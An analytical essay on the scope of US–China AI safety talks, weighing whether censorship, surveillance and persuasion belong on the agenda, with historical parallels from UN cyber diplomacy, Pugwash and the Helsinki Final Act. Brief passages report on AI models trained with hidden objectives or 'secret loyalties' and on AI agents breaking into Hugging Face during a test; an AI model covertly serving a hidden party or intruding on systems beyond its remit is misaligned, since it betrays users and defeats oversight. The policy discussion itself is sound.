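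The second step needs the most support. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), Stephen Clare points out that even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely lasted more than a few decades. Internal resistance, war or a succession struggle usually brought them down. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks willing to obey, and AI could weaken internal resistance in particular by reducing that need. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI systems could process surveillance data without millions of willing officials.

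In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that anyone who needs that many workers has to convince them the project is at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce wouldn't have to. Hadshar also describes how a head of state could stage a coup using military AI systems that developers had trained to obey that leader instead of the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers the same danger under the name "self-coup", a seizure of power by people who already hold office.

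None of this shows that such a dictatorship is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, partly because other countries would have strong reasons to resist it. *David Althaus's Shortform* gives a considerably higher probability, but Althaus says he hasn't thought much about the number, and it is for an outcome that is easier to bring about, a regime that controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future.

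Neither estimate covers the case that matters most for a US–China agenda. A regime that used AI to rule a billion people for a century, and then fell, wouldn't count towards Clare's 1 in 30,000, though most people would call it a catastrophe.

The argument seems right that "catastrophic" isn't a neutral filter. That doesn't mean organisers should add dictatorship to the list, because they can answer the fourth step by stating their second standard, that both sides must want to prevent the harm. The heading "catastrophic risks that both governments want to prevent" is more accurate than "catastrophic risks", though clumsier.

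### A Chinese objection from the opposite direction

Chinese officials could also complain that the list is incomplete. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 aims to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A list of weapons and runaway systems covers humanity's survival and part of national security, but leaves out social stability.

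Jinghan Zeng, in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), traces China's rules on generative AI partly to the success of ChatGPT, which made China anxious about falling behind the United States and about threats to ideological and regime security. According to *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is unclear how far companies will follow the national standards that reflect this security worry.

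The two objections conflict, because the Western critic fears a state with too much control over its people and the Chinese official fears one with too little. Leaving both subjects out is formally even-handed, but in practice each government carries on at home as before, which suits Chinese censors much better than the people they censor.

The technical part of the problem offers some common ground. Hadshar worries about "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to work normally but covertly serves one person or a small group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses a similar danger. Someone who tampers with a model during development might give it hidden objectives and so gain covert influence over whoever relies on it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives,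 but nobody has established whether such tampering would work in practice.

A session on detecting hidden loyalties could fit a narrow agenda, since both governments would presumably like to know whether a model secretly serves a company or a foreign power. But it wouldn't address open loyalties, such as the Chinese army's loyalty to the Communist Party. A Chinese negotiator would hardly accept a rule that military AI must put the law above the party. The IDAIS red line on power seeking wouldn't help either, because it applies to AI systems and not to the people who command them.

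### Whether silence does harm

The simplest objection to a narrow scope is that political harms go undiscussed. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues for the broader definition in its title. It calls for limits on exports of surveillance and opinion-shaping technology, human-rights checks on AI supply chains, and global standards that ban undisclosed political censorship. It also warns that companies in open societies could follow the example of Chinese companies if profit is their only guide.

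Defenders of the narrow scope can reply that leaving a subject out of one forum doesn't endorse anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no rules on press freedom, and nobody takes that as approval of its members' censorship. Open Forum's proposals are also meant for democratic governments, which can restrict exports or require checks on suppliers without China's agreement. An American scientist could support all of these proposals and still attend three days of talks on pathogens in Shanghai.

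Pointing to other forums is a weaker defence of the narrow scope than it first appears. China hasn't signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. It did adopt UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but the recommendation isn't binding, and the United States wasn't a member of UNESCO at the time. The omission does much less harm if the same experts discuss surveillance at another meeting, but the critics have a point if organisers can't name a forum where both countries are present.

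### Whether a joint statement lends respectability

A statement could also do harm by raising its signatories' standing. Chinese officials could, for example, publicise a photograph of Western Turing Award winners beside the heads of Chinese institutes and present it as international approval of how China governs AI. This would be easier because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese reader told that the scientists agreed on AI *anquan* may think of content rules as well as pathogens.

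The scientists might answer that they represent only themselves and that each side lends the other respectability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes state power growing through AI surveillance and automated administration, and notes that democratic governments have also invested much more in AI surveillance. A Chinese scientist could worry about making that surveillance look respectable. The comparison is imperfect, because an American who objects to surveillance can usually say so in public. Still, scientists who refused to sign with anyone whose government misuses AI would have few partners.

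Nobody seems to have tested whether joint statements have this effect. A researcher could collect every mention of the IDAIS statements by Chinese regulators and state media and record what the writer used it to support. Citations defending content rules would support the charge, while citations about weapons and loss of control would count against it. The researcher could also check whether Western signatories criticised Chinese censorship less often after they signed.

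Organisers can reduce the risk with one sentence saying that the signatories take no position on national rules about political content. If Chinese participants refused even that, their refusal would be a reason to take the charge more seriously.

### Whether future harms crowd out present ones

Another complaint is that scientists who talk only about catastrophes may draw attention, money and officials' time away from people who already need help. Those people live under censorship and surveillance now, whereas no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control.

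The *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, reasoning that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. They left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. The panel may treat privacy better than the report did or give it less attention, but it has not yet published enough for readers to compare the two.

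A small dialogue probably diverts little effort from political harms, since few IDAIS signatories would otherwise have spent those days defending journalists. The talks also address present dangers, as the London statement on cyberattacks shows. Funders and ministries would provide better evidence of diversion. The charge would look strong if the same funders cut grants for work on surveillance while increasing grants for work on catastrophic risk.

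Critics also need to decide which political harm they want on the agenda. This complaint is about repression today, while the argument about dictatorship is about a future in which AI makes repression permanent. The future danger may be more neglected. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce AI-enabled power concentration, while many people in government, law and civil society work on concentrated power in general. A session on today's censorship would do little to address her concern.

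### What happened when others tried a wider list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, lists a wide range of dangers, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Defenders of a narrow scope often predict that a wider one would produce no statement at all, and the call is evidence against the simple version of that prediction.

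The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the four founders of IDAIS, as well as Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng's institute signed too, along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and the developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The director general of Reporters Without Borders and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, also signed. The campaign's website quotes another signatory, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, warning about human rights violations, so signing beside Chinese institutions evidently hasn't stopped her from speaking about them.

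The Chinese signatories agreed to something fairly limited. The call names no country and no specific prohibition. Its organisers' website gives ten examples of possible red lines, including a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the organisers say that the campaign endorses none in particular and that the explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. Yao's signature therefore shows that a prominent Chinese scientist can sign a text that treats human rights violations as a danger of AI, but not that he wants to ban mass surveillance.

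The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, went into more detail. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed session at the Roundtable's December 2025 meeting in London. The session's 76 participants came from 16 countries, and their proposals fell into seven areas, including "human rights & justice". The Future Society, which also helps to run the Global Call, stresses that the proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

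| Subject | Global Call's examples | Proposals at the Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No monitoring or targeting of people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression |
| Courts and official decisions | None | No criminal sentences decided by AI; a right to challenge decisions that AI influences |
| Persuasion | No mass manipulation with systems that persuade better than human experts | No public release of systems that shift beliefs on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy |
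| Weapons of mass destruction | No deployment of systems that help develop them | No answers that help malicious actors develop them |
| Political censorship | None | None |

The Athens participants discussed "algorithmic censorship" (last row), in which a system withholds information from certain users, but they listed it as a means of manipulation and proposed no red line against it. So neither of these wider lists prohibits a chatbot from refusing to discuss a banned protest. An organiser who adopted either list would still leave out the subject on which China and the West disagree most openly.

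Neither of the two projects asked states to sign, so it is hard to tell whether breadth lost them any government support. The Global Call's organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They say the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark sent representatives to their workshops, but they don't name the United States or China. A human rights category could have kept both countries away, but so could their rivalry. A narrower scope doesn't guarantee that both will take part either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

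Athens participants thought that geopolitics limits the reach of red lines based on human rights. When discussing autonomous weapons, some feared that non-democratic states would stall UN negotiations or weaken the standards. But they also expected US–China competition to obstruct new rules on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

There is one sign that human rights fare worse as a campaign approaches governments. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas came up at every workshop:

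- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Human rights and justice was a full category at Athens but isn't among the six. The organisers also describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. But the six also omit control of critical infrastructure, a much less sensitive Athens category, so the shorter list may only reflect what people mentioned most often.

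The weapons treaties again give drafters precise wording to start from, and several Athens participants wanted to extend them to AI instead of negotiating anything new. The surveillance proposal is less precise because it protects "lawful expression", and each state decides what is lawful. China treats incitement to subvert state power as a crime, so it could accept the wording and keep watching the same people. But the participants had similar trouble defining runaway systems. Some thought any threshold for self-improving AI would be arbitrary, since companies already use AI to improve AI. The vagueness seems to come more from the subject itself than from the number of harms on the list.

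Individuals can clearly agree on a wide list in an appeal. UNESCO's recommendation shows that governments, including China's, will also accept broad language when it doesn't bind them. Yao's signature doesn't show whether Washington and Beijing would accept a wide list with inspections attached, and that is still unknown.

### Persuasion as the borderline case

Persuasion is hard to classify as either a catastrophic risk or political content. When Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report, they dropped bias and privacy but kept a section on manipulation, which suggests that they consider it a frontier risk. The section also shows why an American might treat much of the subject as free speech. Experts commonly define manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as influencing them through honest argument, but researchers disagree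 about how to tell the two apart.

The effects in experiments are large enough to take seriously. All the studies in the report date from before December 2025:

| What the AI tried to influence | Change with AI | Change with human-written or human persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to trivia questions | 17 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Agreement with political propaganda | 21 percentage points | 23 percentage points |
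| Belief in conspiracy theories | Down 16.5 percentage points | Not tested |

The propaganda study used real covert propaganda as its human-written comparison. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Only about 1 percent of the social media content that people flagged as misleading was AI-generated, and distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

The conspiracy study shows the difficulty best. A chatbot argued with people against a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief was still weaker two months later. Many Americans would call that education. A Chinese regulator could use the same method to talk a student out of believing an accurate account of a massacre, and call it correcting a rumour. The technique and the measured effect could be identical in both cases. A developer who tried to solve this by training models to be truthful would first have to define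 truth, which Bengio and colleagues call a thorny concept.

Drafters could easily hide the disagreement by accident. The Global Call's example on persuasion covers influence operations that target "elections and social stability". An American is likely to focus on elections and a Chinese official on social stability, so both could sign despite disagreeing about what it covers. For example, a campaign urging people to join a peaceful strike might threaten social stability without deceiving anyone.

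A definition based on concealment would be fairer than one based on a message's content or its effect on public order. It would cover a network of fake people run by a model, whoever paid for it, but not a dissident's honest leaflet or a chatbot that openly promotes party doctrine. Athens participants had a similar idea when they singled out systems that covertly serve the company or operator instead of the user. The definition would be a difficult first item for the talks because each government would have to tolerate something it dislikes, and both might resist a rule that applied to their own covert campaigns.

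Organisers who want to include persuasion could begin with fraud. Criminals already use AI-generated messages to trick people into sending money or sensitive information, and both countries prosecute this. Scientists could also compare ways of measuring how persuasive a model is. The trivia experiment needed no political questions, and an American and a Chinese laboratory could each repeat it with the same questions and exchange the results. The results would be of limited use for understanding elections, because people give up a guess about trivia far more easily than a political belief.

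## How long such limits have held in earlier talks

Diplomats argued over whether security talks should cover propaganda and persuasion long before chatbots existed. In UN talks on computer networks, experts kept such content almost entirely out of their agreements for several years, but the subject returned through other channels. American and Soviet scientists kept repression out of their nuclear talks for much longer, although some colleagues thought this sacrificed too much.

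### Cybersecurity and information security

Western diplomats speak of "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of networks, computers and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the content people send over those networks. The difference is similar to the one between "AI safety" and *anquan*.

Russia first brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998. A year later it listed the threats, including the use of information to undermine another state's political, economic and social system. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces how Russia, China and their Central Asian partners developed the idea in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, before taking it back to the UN.

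The UN's first Group of Governmental Experts on information security met in 2004 and 2005 but reached no consensus (IDSA, *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*). The UN disarmament office says one of the main disputes was whether to discuss content at all. Later groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015 (ESIL, *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*). This is some evidence for leaving content out, but other things changed too. For example, the United States reversed a long-standing policy in 2010 (Maurer 2011).

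China and Russia continued to raise political content. In 2011, they joined Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a voluntary code of conduct (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011, *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives*). Much of it concerned hostile acts between states, supply chains and critical infrastructure. But states that signed up would also pledge to help curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism", or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". They would respect the freedom to find and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations".

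So a Chinese blogger would have had whatever freedom Chinese law already allowed. A foreign government that signed would also have promised to help with material on its own territory, such as an exile's website calling for Tibetan independence.

In January 2015, six states submitted a revised code that replaced the reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a much stronger text. But McKune points out that the states quoted mainly the part of the covenant that permits restrictions on speech.

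### What the experts agreed while content stayed out

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), experts from fifteen states, including China, Russia and the United States, "noted" the code of conduct, which in UN usage creates no commitment. They agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology, that states have jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory, and that security efforts must go "hand-in-hand" with respect for human rights.

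The parts on sovereignty and human rights left much open to interpretation. In a statement McKune quotes, China said sovereignty included each government's right to make internet policy according to its own national conditions. An American could cite the sentence on human rights in reply. Some content also remained, because the experts listed terrorists' use of networks to recruit and promote their ideas among the threats.

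In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from twenty states went further and recommended eleven voluntary norms. Several are concrete. For instance, a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or attack its computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with serious intrusions. Another norm calls for full respect for freedom of expression. The experts added that future talks on state security should not duplicate other forums' work on crime, terrorism, human rights and internet governance. This is close to a written clause setting those subjects aside, because it leaves them to other forums.

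The norms have affected diplomacy more than behaviour. RUSI's *UN Norms* treats the 2015 agreement as the high point of the UN negotiations. Devanny's *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) implies that it was a modest achievement. He thinks many of the norms state the obvious, and that hackers' preparations for attacks on infrastructure had become a worse problem by 2025. He blames the lack of enforcement, and also disagreement inside governments, whose military and intelligence agencies may ignore what their diplomats sign. Leaving content out of the talks caused neither problem, and a wider agenda would not have solved them.

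### Why the talks failed in 2017

The next group also failed, but its participants gave reasons other than the argument about content. Karsten Geier, the German chair, told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) that the 25 experts had converged on threats, norms and confidence-building but remained deeply divided over how international law applies and what should happen next. He spent weeks after the last session looking for a compromise, and most, but not all, of the experts could accept his terms.

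The legal dispute was mainly about war. *Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017) gives the American view that the report should clearly affirm the right of self-defence, the laws of armed conflict, and the right to take countermeasures against a state that has broken the law. Markoff argued that without such limits, some states would believe they could do as they liked. *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017) objects that the same passage would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and give powerful states an excuse to punish others. Rodríguez also wanted a binding treaty and a working group open to every country.

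Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) reports that Russia and China also rejected the text. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that Russian, Chinese and Cuban experts opposed mentioning self-defence. Just Security calls the rejection political, arguing that no international lawyer could deny that these rules apply. It may be right about the law, but a small state can accept that the right to self-defence exists and still worry about who would use it first.

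The experts had foreseen this dispute and chose wording in 2015 that hid it. They mentioned the "inherent right of States to take measures" recognised in the UN Charter, but didn't use the word "self-defence". They also listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, the main principles of the laws of war, without naming that body of law. *Back to Square One?*, an analysis from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, credits part of the 2015 success to this "skilfully veiled phrasing".

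So the excluded subject stayed off the agenda, and the talks broke down over a different one, which the experts had covered with vague wording. Geier warned the Assembly against "papering over" the divisions, which the group had already tried to do for two years. An organiser who has kept censorship off an AI agenda should still look for disputes hidden in the remaining items.

### How content came back

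Political content returned to the negotiations in 2018, when they moved from a small group that worked by consensus to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Russia and its co-sponsors proposed a text that repeated most of the 2015 norms. In the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), they also reaffirmed the "right and duty" of states to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference in another state's affairs or harm friendly relations, and recognised a duty to refrain from "hostile propaganda".

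The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. According to a UN account of the committee debate, several delegates complained that the sponsors' use of extracts distorted the expert reports. The Assembly also approved a rival resolution, sponsored by the United States, for a new expert group. For the next few years the UN ran two sets of talks on the same subject.

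By 2021 Western governments had their own reasons to discuss content, including Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by experts from 25 states, again including China, Russia and the United States, noted a "worrying increase" in states' use of covert information campaigns to influence another state's processes and "overall stability". This is narrower than the 2011 code because it concerns secret campaigns by governments against other countries, and it gives no support to censoring a citizen who openly criticises the government. The experts also finally named the laws of war, adding that they apply only in armed conflict, but still did not name self-defence.

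The third route was criminal law, one of the subjects that the 2015 experts had left to other forums. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian-sponsored resolution to start work on a UN cybercrime treaty. During the negotiations Russia proposed offences related to extremism and incitement to subversion, and China proposed one for spreading false information that could cause serious social disorder. None of these offences is in the convention, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024. Most of the offences it requires states to create concern attacks on computers, fraud, the sexual abuse of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Its drafters also specified that nothing in it permits the suppression of free expression.

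But the rules on sharing evidence cover much more than that list. States can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Chinese law allows up to five years for ordinary cases of inciting subversion of state power, so a Chinese prosecutor could ask another member for an exile's emails. That government could refuse, for example if it had good grounds to think the request was meant to punish political opinions, but a government friendly to Beijing might hand the emails over.

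| Text | How states decided | Treatment of content |
|---|---|---|
| Draft code, 2011 | Never adopted | States help curb information that threatens stability |
| Expert report, 2013 | Consensus of 15 experts | Mostly absent, apart from terrorist recruitment and promotion |
| Expert report, 2015 | Consensus of 20 experts | Freedom of expression affirmed; related disputes left to other forums |
| Assembly resolution, 2018 | Majority vote | False news and hostile propaganda in the preamble |
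| Expert report, 2021 | Consensus of 25 experts | Concern about states' covert campaigns abroad |
| Cybercrime convention, 2024 | Adopted without a vote | No offence of political speech, but evidence-sharing may reach it |

The limit held best while any participant could block a text. Later, a majority could bring political content back over Western objections, but when decisions required consensus, it returned only in forms that Western governments could accept or had come to want. Anyone who keeps political content out of an AI dialogue should therefore ask how the next body to take up its text will make decisions, and check the provisions on evidence and cooperation as carefully as the list of harms.

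The UN's last open-ended working group on cyber security finished in July 2025. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) reports that the group agreed on three progress reports and a final report. Governments also agreed to set up a permanent forum. They were still willing to meet 27 years after Russia's first resolution on the subject, but they had added little to the 2015 norms.

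### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made their pledge on commercial hacking two months after the UN published the 2015 expert report. According to Kimmel, neither side trusted the other to apply it, because it covered the theft of trade secrets only if the "intent" was to help companies compete.

Suppose investigators find that hackers have stolen a jet engine design from an American manufacturer. They have to establish who did it, whether a government ordered or knowingly supported it, and why. A Chinese official could answer that the air force wanted to understand American engines, which would make the theft ordinary espionage that the pledge doesn't cover. The design could still reach a state-owned company that builds airliner engines, but outsiders would need to see the orders and trace the files to prove that this was the plan from the start.

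The drafters could have removed the problem by banning all hacking of private companies, but American agencies also spy on foreign companies, which the US government defends when the purpose is national security. It wanted a rule that would stop Chinese spies from helping Chinese firms without restricting its own spies. The disputed word allowed the two governments to agree on the pledge, but it also made the pledge nearly impossible to enforce.

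The pledge may have had some effect. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in network break-ins by groups based in China. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so Chinese military reforms or US criminal charges may explain much of it. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials called the campaign a breach of the pledge. China denied the accusation.

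### Pugwash and the nuclear scientists

The nuclear scientists started earlier and accepted a stricter limit. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. They asked readers to set aside the strong feelings most of them had about communism, and promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one side more than the other. Two years later, 22 people, most of them scientists, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They included Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan.

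Participants in the Pugwash conferences spoke for themselves, met in private and concentrated on technical questions about weapons. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without resident foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

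The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout. Negotiators agreed on it within months because they left out the hardest issue, underground testing. Underground tests continued for decades, and states didn't open a comprehensive ban for signature until 1996, 33 years later. That ban still isn't in force.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such contacts influenced Soviet decisions on nuclear tests and missile defences. Their influence is hard to measure because governments had their own reasons for restraint and the private meetings left few records.

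Pugwash went beyond arms control. By the mid-1960s its participants were also discussing economic development, and in 1967 two Frenchmen in the Pugwash circle carried messages between Henry Kissinger and North Vietnam. Soviet repression never became a regular subject in the same way. In August 1982 Pugwash held its annual conference in Warsaw while Poland was under martial law. Its defenders saw being able to meet anywhere as the point of the organisation. Critics could reasonably ask how the conference looked to people the Polish government had imprisoned.

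### The Academy's two answers to Sakharov's exile

The limit was hardest to keep in the case of Andrei Sakharov, because he was a fellow scientist. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him a foreign associate in 1973. In January 1980, Soviet authorities exiled him to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan.

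The Academy's council responded the following month by suspending joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months. It later extended the suspension, but let exchanges of individual scientists continue. The same year, the Academy set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which began meeting Soviet scientists in 1981. So the Academy made seminars on ordinary science depend on how the Soviet Union treated Sakharov, but exempted talks about nuclear war.

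The exemption proved useful in late 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the official talks on missiles in Europe and the talks on long-range weapons stopped too. Official negotiations didn't resume until March 1985. In the meantime, the committee kept meeting Soviet scientists, including Roald Sagdeev, who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev on arms control. The meetings kept people in contact who would soon have influence, though nobody can show that this prevented a war.

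The suspension is harder to credit with any effect, and it probably didn't free Sakharov. The two academies signed a new exchange agreement in 1986, while he was still in Gorky. Gorbachev, who had many other reasons to want better relations with the West, let him return that December. Soviet scientists may have learned from the suspension that their government's conduct had consequences.

Some scientists thought the Academy had done too little. Thousands joined a campaign called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky, named after three persecuted dissidents, and many pledged to stop professional cooperation with the Soviet Union. They argued that because Soviet officials decided who could travel, every exchange rewarded scientists who had stayed out of trouble and excluded those who hadn't. Sakharov had also argued, in his 1975 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, that peace and human rights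 depend on each other, because people can't trust a government that hides what it does from its own citizens.

The Soviet biological weapons programme lends that argument some support. In the mid-1980s the Academy's committee also began talks with Soviet scientists about biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then running an enormous secret programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed. The committee was unlikely to learn of it through talks that depended on official permission.

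Sakharov didn't want nuclear talks to wait for progress on human rights. In 1983 he wrote from exile to Sidney Drell, an American physicist who worked on arms control, that preventing nuclear war had absolute priority over other questions. Four Soviet academicians then attacked him in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Sakharov arguably suffered most from the talks' narrow agenda, but he supported its main purpose. He never accepted that scientists should also keep quiet about repression outside the talks.

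### Helsinki and the opposite method

In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a legally non-binding agreement that covered both security and human rights. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. Western governments agreed that nobody would change those borders by force, in return for promises on human rights, family contacts and access to information.

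Soviet leaders probably expected to ignore those promises, and for some years they largely did. But Soviet newspapers had printed the text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to record violations. The authorities arrested Orlov the next year, and by 1982 arrests and forced emigration had shut the group down. Similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up meetings. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this pressure helped to end communist rule, though economic failure and Gorbachev's choices also contributed, which makes the effect of the pressure hard to measure.

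Only governments could make such a trade. A group of AI scientists can't offer China recognition of a border or anything comparable.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear scientists could separate their subject from repression more easily than AI scientists can. A better seismometer helps a government detect explosions but not monitor what its citizens read, while a better classifier can also help a censor. In this respect, AI talks are closer to cyber diplomacy, where defenders and secret police both want to know what is passing through a network.

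Another difference is that governments owned the nuclear warheads and employed the people who designed them, so a government that accepted an idea from Pugwash could act on it. Much of the expertise on AI safety, as Kimmel notes, is in companies, universities and independent organisations. The 2015 cyber experts addressed their norms to states and only suggested that companies take part "as appropriate". A similar promise by states on AI would depend on firms that hadn't made it, and an academy that wanted to protest against an arrest couldn't suspend those firms' contacts with each other.

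Company scientists have one advantage over the physicists. A physicist who came home from Pugwash convinced that a weapon was too dangerous still had to persuade a government. The head of an AI laboratory can change how the company tests its models within weeks, without a treaty, but can also drop the new tests just as quickly when a competitor releases a better model.

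## What happens when governments take over the agenda

The Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and resumed them in 2026. They have announced very few agreements, and none concerns political content. But at the first meeting, American officials complained about China's "misuse" of AI, and Chinese state media now mention deepfakes and false information when covering the new talks.

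### Whether the experts set the official agenda

An organiser's choice of scope matters more if governments later adopt it, and the order of events suggests that they may have. In April 2026, the IDAIS scientists in London put cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors first. A month later, after Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Concordia AI reports that, around the same time, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and in November Bessent announced plans to exchange testing practices.

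The order of events doesn't show that the experts influenced the governments, because both may have been reacting to the same news. On April 7, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this announcement the turning point for official talks. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face during a test, which gave both governments a reason to want an incident channel whether or not they had read Xiao.

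In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the legal scholar Karman Lucero makes the stronger claim that Track II talks are "often necessary" to prepare for agreements between governments. But in his main example, China's crackdown on fentanyl factories, Biden raised the matter with Xi first, and the unofficial talks came after the leaders had agreed. This suggests that experts can help carry out a deal, which is different from putting the issue on the agenda.

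*Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, published in June 2026 in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, mentions Track II channels as a sign that the two countries can work together on AI, but doesn't credit them with any particular proposal.

Better evidence would be an official's account of which paper changed a government's position, or an unusual phrase that moved from an unofficial text into an official draft. Both are hard to find for the 2026 talks, perhaps partly because Track II lets governments deny any connection, which makes any influence difficult to trace.

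### Geneva, May 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter by a former practitioner of international law, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although the ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. The delegation also included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is in charge of content security.

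Lucero's explanation for the result is that the Chinese government treated the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States, while the Americans wanted to discuss particular dangers. This fits the delegations better than MacCarthy and Schonander's account, in which the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That account seems too simple, because the two leading Americans, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, worked on technology policy, and the Chinese delegation included several regulators.

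The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to Geopolitechs, this probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and American officials had voters to consider in an election year. If that is right, the American side brought political harms into the first official meeting, two months after the IDAIS scientists in Beijing had left them out of their red lines.

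The Chinese delegation objected to American limits on technology. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the delegation tried to get the limits reversed and suggested joint research projects. According to Lucero, it also resisted American efforts to discuss AI risks separately from export controls. Many Chinese experts considered the risks abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

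Geopolitechs found similar differences among experts outside the talks. Americans wanted to know whether China took AI-assisted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons seriously. Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI. Some also thought China was ahead on regulation, since its companies already had to watermark output and pass safety evaluations, while American companies mostly made voluntary promises. They had little confidence that the US government would ever regulate AI.

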